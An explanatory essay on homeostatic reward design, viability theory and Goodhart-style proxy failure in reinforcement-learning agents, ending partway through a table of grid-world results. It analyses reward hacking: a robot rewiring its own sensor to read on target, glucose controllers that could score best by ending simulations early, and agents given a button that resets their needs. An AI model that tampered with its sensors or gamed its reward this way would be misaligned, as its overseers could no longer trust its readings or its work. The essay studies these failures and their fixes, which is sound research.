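# Set-point error as a proxy for viability: how an agent can keep its internal readings on target and still endanger its survival

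## Internal variables, targets and staying alive

An animal survives only while its temperature, blood sugar, blood oxygen and other internal quantities stay within bounds, and much of what it does, from shivering to searching for food, helps keep them there. Engineers have built some machines to work the same way, including learning agents that are rewarded for keeping a battery charge or temperature near a target. In both cases, the distance from the target is a measurable proxy for viability, which no sensor can read directly. Viability is the agent's capacity to go on living or working, given its true state and surroundings.

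Bringing internal readings closer to their targets usually helps an agent survive. A chilled animal, for example, is usually better off if it warms itself. But an agent can also bring every internal reading to its target and end up closer to death than before. Researchers in reinforcement learning, animal behaviour and medicine have all described such cases.

### Homeostasis and set-points

In the nineteenth century, the French physiologist Claude Bernard pointed out how constant conditions inside the body remain while those outside it change. The American physiologist Walter Cannon named this constancy homeostasis in 1926. *Stratodynamics* recounts that Cannon also described the mechanism behind it, in which sensors detect a variable's value and effectors (sweat glands, muscles, blood vessels) act when that value crosses a threshold, so that the variable settles within a defended range.

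The mechanism is a negative feedback loop, which *Homeostatic medicine* divides into four parts: the controlled variable, a sensor that monitors it, a comparator that compares the sensor's reading with a specified value, and effectors that act on the variable. The feedback is negative because the effectors oppose the change that the sensor detected. In positive feedback, the effectors amplify the change.

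A regulated variable is an internal quantity that an agent acts to keep within limits. Its target value is the set-point, and the distance between the sensed value and the set-point is the set-point error. The comparator that computes this error receives only the sensor's reading, so an error of zero can mean that the variable is on target, or that it is off target and the sensor is wrong.

The human body uses this loop to keep its core temperature near 37 °C. When the core warms a little, blood vessels in the skin widen and more heat escapes. If it warms further, sweating does most of the cooling. When the core cools, the vessels narrow and the muscles shiver. Behaviour is also part of the loop, since moving into the shade or putting on a coat affects core temperature too.

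Physiologists disagree about what controls this loop. *Fundamental Concepts of Human Thermoregulation and Adaptation to Heat* gives the standard account, in which the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, works as a thermostat with a set-point for core temperature. *Thermoregulation as a non-unified system* replaces the thermostat with several independent loops, each with its own sensors and effectors, which stay coordinated only because they all act on the same body temperature. *Homeothermy, microclimate and heat tolerance* accepts more than one set-point. The set-point for sweating is the core temperature at which sweating begins, shivering has another, and the body settles at a balance point between them. Set-points are also disputed for variables other than temperature. *Population correlations do not support the existence of set points* argues against them for calcium and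 glucose in the blood, and *Variable setpoint as a relaxing component in physiological control* lists whether set-points exist, and whether they are fixed or variable, among the puzzles that have occupied the field for decades.

The link between set-point error and survival depends little on whether the body stores a target as a number, as long as it defends a value as if it had one. Whether that value can move matters much more, because the body will defend a bad value as persistently as a good one. In a machine, the existence of a stored target is less open to dispute, because the set-point is a number that someone entered.

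### Limits, and the states from which an agent can stay inside them

Survival depends on keeping certain variables within limits, which is a looser requirement than holding them at a set-point, the value a regulator aims for. W. Ross Ashby, a British researcher in cybernetics (the study of control in animals and machines), pointed out that an organism's variables differ enormously in how much they matter to its life. A man whose hair is cut from four inches to one is unharmed, but a man whose systolic blood pressure falls from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30 soon dies. Ashby used the term "essential variables" for quantities like blood pressure, which are closely linked to one another and must each stay within limits. Di Paolo (2006) concludes from this that behaviour is adaptive if it helps keep the essential variables within their limits.

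Ashby's idea can be expressed geometrically, with each possible combination of values for all the variables of the organism and its environment as a point in a space, called a state. The limits on the essential variables mark off a region of states in which the organism is alive. McShaffrey and Beer (2026), in *Viability Space Decomposition*, distinguish death, the moment when the state crosses the region's boundary, from dying, a process that takes time and happens entirely inside the region, while every essential variable is still within its limits.

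So checking the limits alone cannot distinguish a healthy organism from a doomed one. Viability theory, which the French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin began to develop in 1976, provides a way to do so. *Viability Theory* (Aubin, Bayen and Saint-Pierre, 2011) compares two starting states within the limits. From the first, every possible path breaks the limits in finite time, while from the second, at least one path stays within them indefinitely, although another does not. The second state belongs to the viability kernel, the set of all states from which some course of action keeps the system within its limits indefinitely.

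The definition is short when time runs in steps. Let K be the set of states within the limits, and let Φ(x) be the set of states that the system can reach in one step from state x. Then

Viab(K) = { x₀ in K : there is a sequence x₀, x₁, x₂, … with every xₙ₊₁ in Φ(xₙ) and every xₙ in K }.

One such sequence is enough. The states from which every sequence stays in K form a smaller set, the invariance kernel. In the chapter *Viability and Capturability*, Aubin et al. also distinguish viability from equilibrium, the condition of a system that has come to rest. A system can come to rest outside its limits or stay within them forever without coming to rest, so a steady reading is not by itself evidence of viability.

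*A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr and colleagues, 2019) describes a spaceship hovering over a planet whose gravity grows stronger near the ground. The ship can be in one of five states, numbered from the top down, and in each it can fire its thrusters at either of two levels or let itself fall. State 5 is a crash. From states 1, 2 and 3 the ship can stay up indefinitely, though in state 3 only one choice of thrust keeps it up, and it can no longer climb back to the states above. In state 4 the ship has not yet crashed, but gravity already exceeds what its thrusters can overcome, so a crash is unavoidable. If state 4 were the set-point for altitude, the set-point error there would still be zero.

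Set-point error can rank a doomed robot above a safe one. Suppose a robot has a set-point of 60 units of charge, uses one unit per step whether it moves or stands still, and stops for good if its charge reaches zero away from the only charger. If it has c units of charge and is d steps from the charger, the viability kernel, the set of states from which it can save itself, consists of the states with c ≥ d. A robot with 60 units that is 80 steps away is exactly on target but will run out of charge before it reaches the charger. A robot with 30 units that is 10 steps away is 30 units off target but can dock with 20 units left. The error ranks these two states wrongly because it leaves out d, which depends on the robot's surroundings rather than its battery.

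A person's body temperature can also be on target while their survival is in danger. Sweat cools the skin only if the surrounding air can take up more water, so sweating cannot help a person in a room full of saturated air at 45 °C. Even if their core temperature is exactly 37 °C, they are in the viability kernel only if they can open the door and leave.

A state is in the kernel if the agent could survive from it, whether or not it actually does. McShaffrey and Beer study agents whose behaviour is already fixed. They call a state asymptotically viable if the agent persists indefinitely from it, and transiently viable if the agent eventually dies. The robot with 30 units of charge is in the kernel, but if its rule is to wait until the charge falls to 5 before setting off, it will stop halfway to the charger. An objective meant to keep an agent alive must therefore steer it along one of the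 courses of action that would let it survive.

Agents regulate by set-points rather than by the kernel mostly because the kernel is hard to compute. Algorithms that compute it need an accurate model of how the system behaves, and Aubin et al. concede that the tables these algorithms use become very large once the state has more than four or five dimensions. Simulation cannot show that a state is viable indefinitely, because a computer can follow a path only for a finite number of steps. Researchers who want to use the idea in practice therefore relax it. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires safety only over a finite horizon and with high probability. Heim and colleagues do without a model and have the agent learn, by sampling, how many viable actions each state leaves open. However, they can guarantee safety only once the learning is complete, and the agent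 may crash several times before then. An animal is unlikely to survive many such crashes, but it can sense an internal variable such as temperature and compare it with something like a target.

### Learning from reward

A thermostat follows a fixed rule, but many of the agents in question learn. The standard theory of this learning is reinforcement learning, in which an agent uses a numerical reward to improve its behaviour by trial and error. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and passes into a new state. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. Training changes the policy to raise the total reward the agent can expect, usually with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less, so that the agent maximises r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. With γ = 0.9,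 a harm that arrives twenty steps after a benefit of the same size has only about an eighth of its weight.

The theory leaves open what the reward should be. A designer who wants the agent to look after itself can build the reward from regulated variables. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) proposes variables such as available energy, thermal load and strain on the actuators (the motors and joints), with a penalty for deviating from a preferred range. A closely related design combines all the set-point errors into a single number, the drive, and makes the reward equal to the fall in drive from one step to the next. Other designers reward survival itself. The difference matters because a learning agent searches for policies that raise its reward. If some policy lowers the set-point error without helping the agent survive, a thorough search will tend to find it.

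### Goodhart's law and proxy failure

Economists call this hazard Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who described it in 1975 when writing about monetary policy. In its popular form, the law is that a measure stops working once people start to aim at it. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimising a proxy breaks its link to the goal.

*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) opens with a story from colonial Hanoi. In 1902, French officials who feared the plague offered a bounty for dead rats. As the corpses piled up, they began paying for the tails alone, and residents delivered thousands. Before long, people noticed live rats without tails in the city, and some residents had begun to breed rats for the bounty. When the officials ended the scheme, the breeders released their rats and the rat population surged.

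John and colleagues argue that cases like this one share a mechanism with many others in biology, economics and machine learning, and they describe it with four terms. A regulator is the part of a system that gives feedback to bring about a particular state, which is the goal. Agents are whatever the feedback acts on, and they need not be people or even conscious. The proxy is the output or property of the agents on which the regulator bases its feedback.

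In this account, bodies and governments alike rely on proxies when they regulate, for three reasons. They often cannot observe the goal, they cannot foresee every consequence of an action, and they need to rank options to choose consistently between them, which in practice means giving each a single number. The first two problems apply to the viability kernel, which depends on facts outside the body and on everything that might happen later.

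Applying the four terms to an agent with regulated variables takes a little care, because "agent" has two meanings here. It usually means the whole animal or robot, but when John and colleagues apply their scheme to the brain, the agents are the representations of habits and plans that compete for control of behaviour and grow stronger or weaker with reward.

| Part | Hanoi in 1902 | An animal | A learning robot |
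|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | The colonial government | The brain's system for learning from reward | The training algorithm |
| Goal | Fewer rats | Viability | Viability |
| Agents | Residents who deliver tails | Competing habits and plans | Candidate policies |
| Proxy | Number of tails | Sensed distance from set-points | Drive, computed from sensor readings |

The central claim of John and colleagues is that optimising an imperfect proxy creates pressure for the proxy to diverge from the goal. This pressure arises when feedback has consequences for the agents, which pushes the proxy up, and when the system is complex enough to contain causes of the proxy that are partly independent of the goal. For example, if rat tails are the proxy for reducing the number of rats, killing a wild rat serves both proxy and goal, while breeding rats for their tails serves only the proxy. Since actions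 that serve the proxy alone are often easier than actions that serve both, optimisation shifts effort towards them. This doesn't require intent, because blind variation with selection will also arrive at the easier actions, given time. John and colleagues also suppose that the more complex the system, the less likely proxy and goal are to share an optimum, but they admit that this has not yet been rigorously tested.

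Pressure on a proxy does not guarantee failure, meaning any divergence from the goal, however partial. Some proxies have a direct causal link to the goal that nobody can fake, and others remain informative even when inflated. For living things, the most important check is natural selection on the regulator itself. Animals whose set-points led them to an early death left no descendants, so the set-points that survive are mostly sound in the environments where they evolved. This is a reason to trust an animal's set-points, but only in conditions that its ancestors met. A robot's set-points have no such history unless its designers test them against survival.

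Whether maximising a proxy does harm depends on the starting point. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth describes a model in which the true value of a state is the sum of two features, x and y, while the proxy counts only x. Limited resources mean that 2ˣ + 2ʸ may not exceed 20. Maximising the proxy drives y down to its lower bound of 0 and x up to about 4.25. This is an instance of a theorem by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell that, under a resource limit of this kind, maximising a proxy pushes every feature it omits to its lowest possible value. From x = y = 3, true value falls from 6 to 4.25. From x = y = 2, it rises slightly, from 4 to 4.25, because y had little room to fall. Optimising a proxy can thus be harmless, or even useful, when the neglected features cannot fall far.

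The theorem does not apply directly to set-points because it assumes a proxy that always improves with more of what it measures. A set-point error cannot go below zero, so an agent on target gains nothing by pushing its temperature or charge further. Set-points therefore create less pressure than a proxy such as a count of rat tails. The remaining pressure affects how the agent gets the error to zero, and some ways of doing so take little effort but draw on things that no sensor records.

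In the commentary *Proxy failure as a feature of adaptive control systems*, Pernu (2024) objects that the target article's terms "goal" and "failure" make sense only from somebody's point of view, and asks whose. Pernu describes a controller, a target system and a signal that informs the controller about the target's state. Proxy failure requires the target system to adjust its own state in response to the controller; a breakdown in the signal is not enough. The two systems are then adaptive controllers coupled in a loop, and each can be said to steer the other. In addiction, the person's long-term aims have failed even though the dopamine system, a part of the brain central to learning from reward, is working as it should. Pernu argues that one can call this outcome a failure or a success only from the standpoint of some larger system, and grants that making the notion of adaptive control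 precise remains an open problem.

The point is fair, and a similar one arises in economics. Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued in 1988 that people who take addictive drugs are acting on their preferences. John and colleagues remark that this view rules out this kind of failure by assumption. Taking viability as the goal settles the matter by adopting the standpoint of the whole animal or machine. For bodies, there is a good argument for this choice, because a dopamine system does not outlive the person it belongs to. But that does not show that survival is all that a person, or a robot's owner, has reason to care about.

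### Three routes to failure

An agent's reward depends on a reading and a target, but its survival depends on its actual state and on what happens afterwards. Reward and survival can diverge in at least three ways.

Sensor tampering changes the reading of a regulated variable without a matching change in the variable. If a robot rewires its battery gauge to show the target of 60 units, its set-point error is zero, but its battery holds no more charge than before.

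Tolerance drift occurs when the set-point or alarm threshold shifts towards a harmful state, so that the state registers as less of an error. The sensor may remain accurate. The drift can also occur without anything optimising the proxy, and then it is not strictly a Goodhart effect.

A correction causes delayed harm when it returns a variable to its set-point but does damage later, or to another variable that nobody measures. This can happen even when the set-point is sensible. The lower the agent's discount factor, the less the later damage affects what it learns.

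## Reward for moving closer to the target: what the proof covers

Rewarding an agent for bringing its internal readings closer to their targets is meant to keep the agent healthy. The main mathematical support for this approach comes from the computational neuroscientists Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin, who proved that an agent maximising this reward also keeps its readings as close to their targets as it can over time. The proof is sound, but it covers only readings and targets, and concluding that the agent will survive requires several further assumptions.

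### The drive and the reward

Keramati and Gutkin, in *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (2011), set out to combine theories of homeostasis with reinforcement learning. Theories of homeostasis explain why a hungry rat needs food, but not how it learns where to find it. Reinforcement learning explains how animals learn to obtain rewards such as food, but not why a food pellet is more rewarding to a hungry rat than to a full one. They linked the two with an idea from the American psychologist Clark Hull, who argued in the 1940s that outcomes are rewarding because they reduce needs.

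To make Hull's idea exact, Keramati and Gutkin treat the body's internal state H as a point with one coordinate for each regulated variable: h₁ might be blood sugar, h₂ temperature, and so on. The set-points h₁*, h₂*, … form another point, H*. The drive is a measure of the distance between the two:

D(H) = ( |h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + … )^(1/m)

When m and n are both 2, this is the ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance. The reward for a step is the fall in drive:

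rₜ = D(Hₜ) − D(Hₜ₊₁)

Suppose an animal is 3 units short of energy and 4 units too cold. Its drive is √(9 + 16) = 5. A meal that restores the 3 units of energy lowers the drive to 4, so the reward is 1. If the animal had been at its target temperature, the same meal would have lowered the drive from 3 to 0, and the reward would have been 3. Eating beyond the set-point raises the drive again, so the reward for the extra food is negative.

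Keramati and Gutkin (2014) show in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* that their drive formula, with n greater than m and m greater than 1, reproduces several known facts about animals. Rats work harder for larger portions of food, and harder still when hungry. Hunger weakens interest in sex. Animals also tend to avoid gambles, and so does the simulated agent, because one large deviation raises its drive more than several small ones. These results are evidence that brains compute something like a drive, but not that lowering the drive keeps an animal alive.

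### Why maximising the reward minimises the error

Write Dₜ for the drive at step t. An agent that starts with drive D₀ and has discount factor γ collects

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Every drive after D₀ appears twice in this sum. D₁ has a minus sign in the reward for arriving at it and a plus sign, multiplied by γ, in the reward for leaving it. Together these come to −(1 − γ)D₁. In the same way D₂ leaves −(1 − γ)γD₂, and the whole sum collapses, or telescopes, to

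D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent cannot change D₀, and 1 − γ is positive when γ is below 1. So any behaviour that maximises the total reward also minimises the sum in the last bracket, which is the discounted deviation from the set-point.

With γ = 0.9 and a starting drive of 3, an agent that reaches the target in one step collects a total discounted reward of 3. One that passes through drives of 2 and 1 on the way collects 2.71. One that strays to 5 and then jumps to the target collects 2.5.

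On a path that never ends, the formula's weights 1 − γ, (1 − γ)γ, (1 − γ)γ² and so on add up to 1. The total reward is therefore the starting drive minus a weighted average of all later drives, with the near future weighted most.

An agent that minimises this average will sometimes leave its set-point on purpose. Suppose the drive is the square of the error, and a cue warns an animal that cold is about to lower its temperature by 2 degrees. If the animal waits, it spends one step at a drive of 4. If it shivers beforehand and warms itself by 1 degree, it spends one step a degree too warm and the next a degree too cold, each at a drive of 1. Keramati and Gutkin prove that warming by half the expected drop is the best policy when γ is just below 1. Rats did something similar in a 1980 experiment that gave them a cue before each injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight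 days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared, and when the cue came without the ethanol, the rats became warmer than normal.

The 2014 proof compares only paths that end at the set-point. This matters little, since the algebra works for any endless path on which the drive stays bounded. In the reports that *eLife* published with the paper, one referee raised the more serious objection that Keramati and Gutkin had in effect assumed their conclusion by defining the drive as distance from the set-point. Keramati and Gutkin responded by adding "within this framework" to the abstract's claim to have proved that seeking reward is equivalent to physiological stability. In the proof, "stability" means only a low discounted drive.

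### What happens without discounting

If γ equals 1, the factor 1 − γ is zero, so the score is the starting drive minus the final drive, regardless of the path between them. A person whose temperature went from 37 °C to 45 °C and back would score zero, the same as a person who stayed at 37 °C throughout, because the reward for returning to 37 °C would cancel the penalty for leaving it. The shivering animal would also have no reason to prepare for the cold, because every amount of shivering would score the same.

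Keramati and Gutkin see this as a reason animals discount the future, because without discounting, a reward-seeking agent would be indifferent between a safe path and one that threatens its survival. Karl Friston, the neuroscientist who proposed the free energy principle (a theory that organisms act to avoid improbable states), reviewed the paper and found the argument confused. He pointed out that in standard reinforcement learning, an agent adds up reward along the whole path, so the path matters with or without discounting.

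Unlike most rewards, drive-reduction rewards are differences, so the intermediate terms cancel in an undiscounted sum. Keramati and Gutkin are therefore right that their own reward requires discounting, but it doesn't follow that homeostasis does. The need comes from their choice of reward. If the reward at each step were −D instead, the detour through 45 °C would score badly over any fixed number of steps, even at γ = 1. Another referee thought it more plausible that animals discount because the distant future is uncertain, and Keramati and Gutkin withdrew their claim to have the only explanation.

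### A simulation in which nothing can die

The same referee's more basic objection was that a body that reaches 45 °C cannot return to 37 °C, so an animal cannot learn from experience to avoid getting that hot. Keramati and Gutkin replied with a simulation intended to show that their agent avoids extreme states without having to reach them first.

The simulated agent has one internal variable, with a set-point of 0 and a starting value of 30. On each trial it moves the variable up or down by one unit. Before it has learned anything it moves at random, but a long run of moves in one direction is unlikely, and each move away from the set-point brings an immediate punishment that makes the next one less likely. One agent ran for a million trials, and its variable never went more than 40 units from the set-point. Among 100,000 agents that ran for 1,500 trials each, the average settled at the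 set-point and the largest deviation was 61.

Learning clearly limits how far these agents drift. With random moves they would typically finish about 39 units (the square root of 1,500) from where they began, and the unluckiest of 100,000 would go much further than 61. But none of the simulated states is lethal, so whether an agent could survive a deviation of 61, about twice the starting deviation, depends on where one sets the lethal limit. If that limit were 50, at least one agent would have died.

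Each move in the simulation is also only one unit, and the next move can undo it, so an agent cannot get trapped like the spaceship in Section 1, which had not yet crashed but could no longer climb. The simulation therefore shows that an agent can learn to turn back from extremes when turning back is always possible. This result does not depend on what the proof requires, because Keramati and Gutkin found that agents avoided extremes at γ = 0 and at γ = 1 as well.

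### When the drive measures the risk of death

Under one assumption, the drive would be an exact guide to survival. Suppose an agent with drive D survives the next step with probability exp(−λD), where λ is a positive constant. On target it is certain to survive, and each extra unit of drive cuts its chances by the same factor. Its chance of surviving many steps is the product of its chances at each:

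exp(−λD₁) × exp(−λD₂) × exp(−λD₃) × … = exp(−λ(D₁ + D₂ + D₃ + …))

The logarithm of the agent's probability of surviving a path is −λ times the drive summed over that path, so the path with the lowest summed drive is also the one the agent is most likely to survive. With λ = 0.01, an agent that stays at a drive of 5 has a 95% chance of surviving each step but less than a 1% chance of surviving a hundred steps.

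This result differs from what the agent minimises in two ways. The agent discounts future drive, while the survival probability depends on the undiscounted sum. And when outcomes are random, the lowest expected drive need not give the best chance of survival. Suppose one option makes λ times the summed drive equal to 3 for certain, and another makes it 0 or 6 with equal odds. The expected drive is the same, but the chance of survival is 5% with the certain option and 50% with the gamble. A starving animal should therefore gamble, but an agent that only minimises expected drive has no reason to prefer the gamble.

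Both mismatches shrink if deaths linked to the drive are rare and the agent also faces a constant risk, 1 − γ per step, of dying from something it cannot influence. Its expected lifetime is then approximately a constant minus a positive multiple of the expected discounted drive, which Keramati and Gutkin's agent minimises. Later drives are discounted because the agent may die before they occur.

So the proxy can be very good. But there is little empirical evidence on whether real drives have anything like this relation to survival. Hulme, Morville and Gutkin (2019), in *Neurocomputational theories of homeostatic control*, describe homeostasis as keeping internal states within bounds compatible with survival, so as to maximise fitness. According to Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, Hulme and colleagues also argued that the properties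 of the drive function fit the survival curves that ecologists use. This makes it plausible that survival falls as the drive rises. However, a similar shape is not enough for the derivation, which also requires a unit of drive to carry the same risk whether it comes from cold or thirst, and whether the variable is too high or too low.

Keramati and Gutkin also propose that the drive equals an organism's "surprise", the negative logarithm of the probability of finding it in a given state. This formula resembles the one above, but its probability reflects how often animals occupy a state, which depends on how easily they get into it as well as on how safe it is. Many well-fed pets are overweight, for example, even though being overweight is unhealthy. Keramati and Gutkin are referring to the range of states a species has evolved to occupy, which is a better guide to safety, but only in surroundings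 like those in which the species evolved.

Friston's review raised the related worry that n, m and the discount factor are ad hoc. Nothing in the theory ties them to survival. Hulme, Friston and three co-authors later wrote in *The Homeostatic Logic of Reward* that existing accounts of homeostatic control rest on implausible assumptions, such as "unprincipled drive functions". A designer with good survival data could avoid this problem by defining the drive as the negative logarithm of the survival probability. But the agent would then be pursuing a consequence-based objective, which scores a state by its effect on later survival, and the set-point would have no special role.

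### The assumptions and the three routes to failure

Even when the drive curve has the right shape, the derivation holds only if the readings are accurate, the set-point lies where survival is most likely, nothing outside the drive affects survival, and the agent looks far enough ahead. Each of the three routes to failure described in section 1 violates at least one of these conditions.

Sensor tampering violates the assumption of accurate readings. With λ = 0.01, an agent that is 5 units off target and has altered its sensor to hide this will compute a drive of zero at every step, yet have less than a 1% chance of surviving a hundred steps. Keramati and Gutkin assume that the agent fully observes its internal state. Their agent estimates the effect of food from taste, and they do state the corresponding condition for this case, which is that the equivalence holds only if the estimates are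 unbiased.

Tolerance drift violates the assumption about the set-point. If the set-point moves 5 units away from the safest state and the agent follows, its drive is again zero while it steadily loses life expectancy. Keramati and Gutkin's proof does not cover this case because their set-point is fixed. They suggest that a set-point shaped by experience could explain drug tolerance and addiction.

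An agent's behaviour alone can't always show whether its sensor is biased or its target has shifted. Keramati and Gutkin model overeating by adding a bonus T to the reward for very tasty food, whatever the agent's needs. Their simulated agent then settles above its set-point. When the drive is the squared error and each portion adds K units of energy, the bonus has exactly the same effect as raising the set-point by T/(2K) or using a sensor that reads T/(2K) too low. If a snack adds 2 units and carries a bonus of 8, the agent eats as if its target were 2 units higher or its energy were 2 units lower.

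Delayed harm often arises because the drive omits something that matters to survival, such as wear on an unmonitored part or, for the robot in section 1, the distance to its charger. Harm can also come too late to affect the agent's choices, even when the drive includes the affected variable.

### Dying on target

The proof also takes for granted that the path continues. Suppose the agent dies on reaching step k and, as is usual in reinforcement learning, its rewards simply stop. The total is then

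D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + … + γᵏ⁻²Dₖ₋₁) − γᵏ⁻¹Dₖ

The last drive, Dₖ, is not multiplied by 1 − γ because no later reward cancels part of it. Its weight is γᵏ⁻¹, which equals the combined weight that step k and all later steps would have had if the agent had lived. Dying at a drive of Dₖ therefore scores the same as staying at that drive forever.

A thirsty animal with a drive of 1 can either drink its fill at a pool, where a crocodile will kill it as it finishes, or live indefinitely on dew and stay slightly thirsty, at a drive of 0.1. Drinking at the pool earns a total reward of 1, and living on dew earns 0.9. These totals are the same for every discount factor below 1, so a more patient agent would still choose the pool.

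An alternative is to give the agent a reward of −D at every step, where D is its current drive. The table compares the two rewards for an agent that starts at a drive of 1, with γ = 0.9.

| What happens | Total drive-reduction reward | Total when each step's reward is −D |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the target at the first step and dies | 1 | 0 |
| Lives for ever at a drive of 0.1 | 0.9 | −1 |
| Lives for ever at a drive of 1 | 0 | −10 |
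| Goes to a drive of 5 at the first step and dies | −4 | −5 |

Both rewards rank death on target above a long and nearly perfect life. The per-step penalty, −D, also ranks death at a drive of 5 above living forever at a drive of 1, a comparison that drive reduction gets right. Both rewards are zero after death. Drive reduction gives zero when the drive doesn't change, so death counts as freezing the drive at its last value. The per-step penalty is zero only when the agent is on target, so death counts as perfect health from then on.

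An animal that starves or freezes dies far from its set-points, so its total reward is as low as if it had stayed in that state forever. This makes drive reduction fairly robust against such deaths. It is less robust against causes of death that the drive leaves out, such as a crocodile attack.

A designer can repair either reward by adding a penalty for dying. For drive reduction, a penalty larger than the highest drive the agent might face by staying alive is enough. For a reward of −D, the penalty must exceed that drive divided by 1 − γ, which is 100 times the drive when γ = 0.99.

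### Controllers for blood glucose

Researchers who train controllers for people with type 1 diabetes have faced this problem in practice. These patients cannot produce insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar (glucose), so the controller reads a glucose sensor and sets the insulin dose. Too much insulin can lower glucose enough to cause coma or death, and too little leaves it high, which does damage over time. Each training simulation ends when the simulated patient's glucose becomes extreme, so the calculation is the same even though the controller cannot die.

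In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control*, Fox, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained such a controller on 30 simulated patients. At each step it received a penalty from a published risk function, which works like a drive but is weighted by danger. The function assigns the same risk, 25, to a glucose level of 70 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), the bottom of the healthy range, and to 280, which is 100 above the top. Because every reward was negative, the controller could in principle do best by ending the simulation as fast as possible, which meant driving the patient's glucose to an unsafe level. Fox and colleagues therefore added a penalty of 100,000 for levels below 10 or above 1,000 mg/dL. At their discount factor of 0.99, the total penalty for keeping a patient at a risk of 25 forever would be 2,500.

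In a test on six patients, the penalty cut catastrophic failures, runs in which glucose fell below 5 mg/dL, from 4.2% to 0.2%. The 4.2% rate is evidence of a real problem, but it also suggests that few of the controllers had learned to end runs early, since one that had would have failed almost every time. Few may have learned this because glucose has to pass through the most heavily penalized states to fall that low. Some of the failures may have come from unstable training instead.

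Average risk was also a poor way to choose among the many versions of a controller that training produces. When Fox and colleagues chose the version with the lowest risk on a set of trial days, nearly a fifth of the later test runs ended in catastrophic failure. When they first discarded every version that had let glucose fall below 30 mg/dL, the rate dropped to 0.07%. This fits Ashby's view that survival depends on staying within limits, which a low average does not guarantee. To adapt a trained controller to a new patient, Fox and colleagues dropped the penalty and added 100 to every reward, so that surviving an ordinary step earned a positive reward.

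Other groups have made similar repairs:

- *Risk plus a fixed penalty.* *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a controller trained on the same kind of risk function, with a penalty of 10,000 if extreme glucose ends the simulation early.
- *Target zones plus a fixed penalty.* In *An Improved Strategy for Blood Glucose Control Using Multi-Step Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the controller loses 1 point when glucose is outside a target zone and not moving back towards it, and 100 points when it falls below 70 or rises above 200 mg/dL. The simulation labels both events "death", although real patients often survive such levels.
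- *Reduction in risk plus a penalty for lost time.* Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, came closest to drive reduction. They forecast glucose for two hours with and without the proposed action, and reward the controller for the risk that the action removes. They also give a small bonus when glucose is in range and the controller leaves it alone. Even so, they charge 2 points for every step remaining when a simulation ends early, "to make early termination strictly worse".

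All four designs penalise an early end, but only Fox and colleagues provide evidence that the penalty was needed, by reporting results with and without it. Hugues Bersini had already used this idea in 1994, when he trained a simulated agent with punishments for leaving a "viability zone". The agent learned to keep its internal variables within bounds.

### Fever, and accepting error now for less error later

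Yoshida and colleagues argue that an agent rewarded for approaching its set-points will sometimes pass up the quickest correction. The agent minimises error over time, so it will accept more error now if that lowers the total. Their example is fever. An infection disturbs the immune system, and the body responds by raising its temperature above its usual set-point. The higher temperature helps to clear the infection, after which both the immune signals and the temperature return to normal.

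Under the formula for total reward, whether the agent allows a fever that would clear an infection depends on the discount factor γ. Suppose the infection causes an immune error of 3 that lasts forever if left alone. A fever adds a temperature error of 4 for five steps, after which both errors are zero. The drive is √(9 + 16) = 5 during the fever and zero afterwards. With γ = 0.9, the weighted average drive is 2.05 with the fever and 3 without it, so the agent allows the fever. With γ = 0.8, the average with the fever rises to 3.36, so the agent suppresses it. The break-even discount factor is about 0.83.

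The defence works for fever, and anticipatory shivering shows that it applies to other cases too. But it works in the fever example only because the agent also measures the immune error. If the agent's drive included only temperature, the fever would count as four units of error with no benefit, and the agent would suppress it at any discount factor below 1. Looking further ahead helps only with harms and benefits that eventually affect the drive.

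The length of a step in clock time also matters. The controller that Fox and colleagues built has a discount factor of 0.99 and makes a decision every five minutes, so everything more than a day ahead gets less than 6% of the total weight. The chronic complications of high blood sugar, however, take years to develop.

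## A simulated agent with a button that resets its needs

An agent can collect only a limited amount of drive-reduction reward, and some researchers regard this limit as a safety advantage. To test whether the limit protects the reward from abuse, Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, gave simulated agents a button that reset all their needs to zero. Almost none of the agents with the button learned their task, even though the reward favoured finishing it.

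### The argument for bounded goals

Roland Pihlakas contrasts two kinds of goal in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*. Many accounts of dangerous AI describe an agent that maximises something without limit, such as the number of paperclips it makes. That agent always has a reason to take more resources, because more paperclips always score higher. An agent that aims to make exactly 100 paperclips has no such reason once it has made them, and making more would lower its score. Pihlakas expects an agent with several such goals to work on whichever is furthest off target, and to rest when it has met them all.

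*From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024; early versions co-written with Joel Pyykkö) adds that bounded goals reduce the incentive for extreme actions and "arguably" reduce Goodhart effects. The hedge is appropriate because an agent with a bounded goal might still tamper with its sensor, or fail to learn the moderate behaviour its reward favours.

### Agents that miss a bounded target

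Pihlakas built a set of small grid worlds to test whether agents can learn bounded goals. In one world the agent collects food, and more is always better. In another it loses points whenever its stomach holds too little or too much food. The table gives average scores for four kinds of agent. Pihlakas trained the deep Q-network, a standard learning algorithm, for about a million steps in each of 100 trials.

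| Agent | More food is always better | Too much food is penalised |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 0.85 | −90.75 |
| Deep Q-network (best version) | 19.88 | −90.68 |
| GPT-4o mini (a language model) | 19.95 | −92.75 |
| Hand-written rules | 19.90 | 8.20 |

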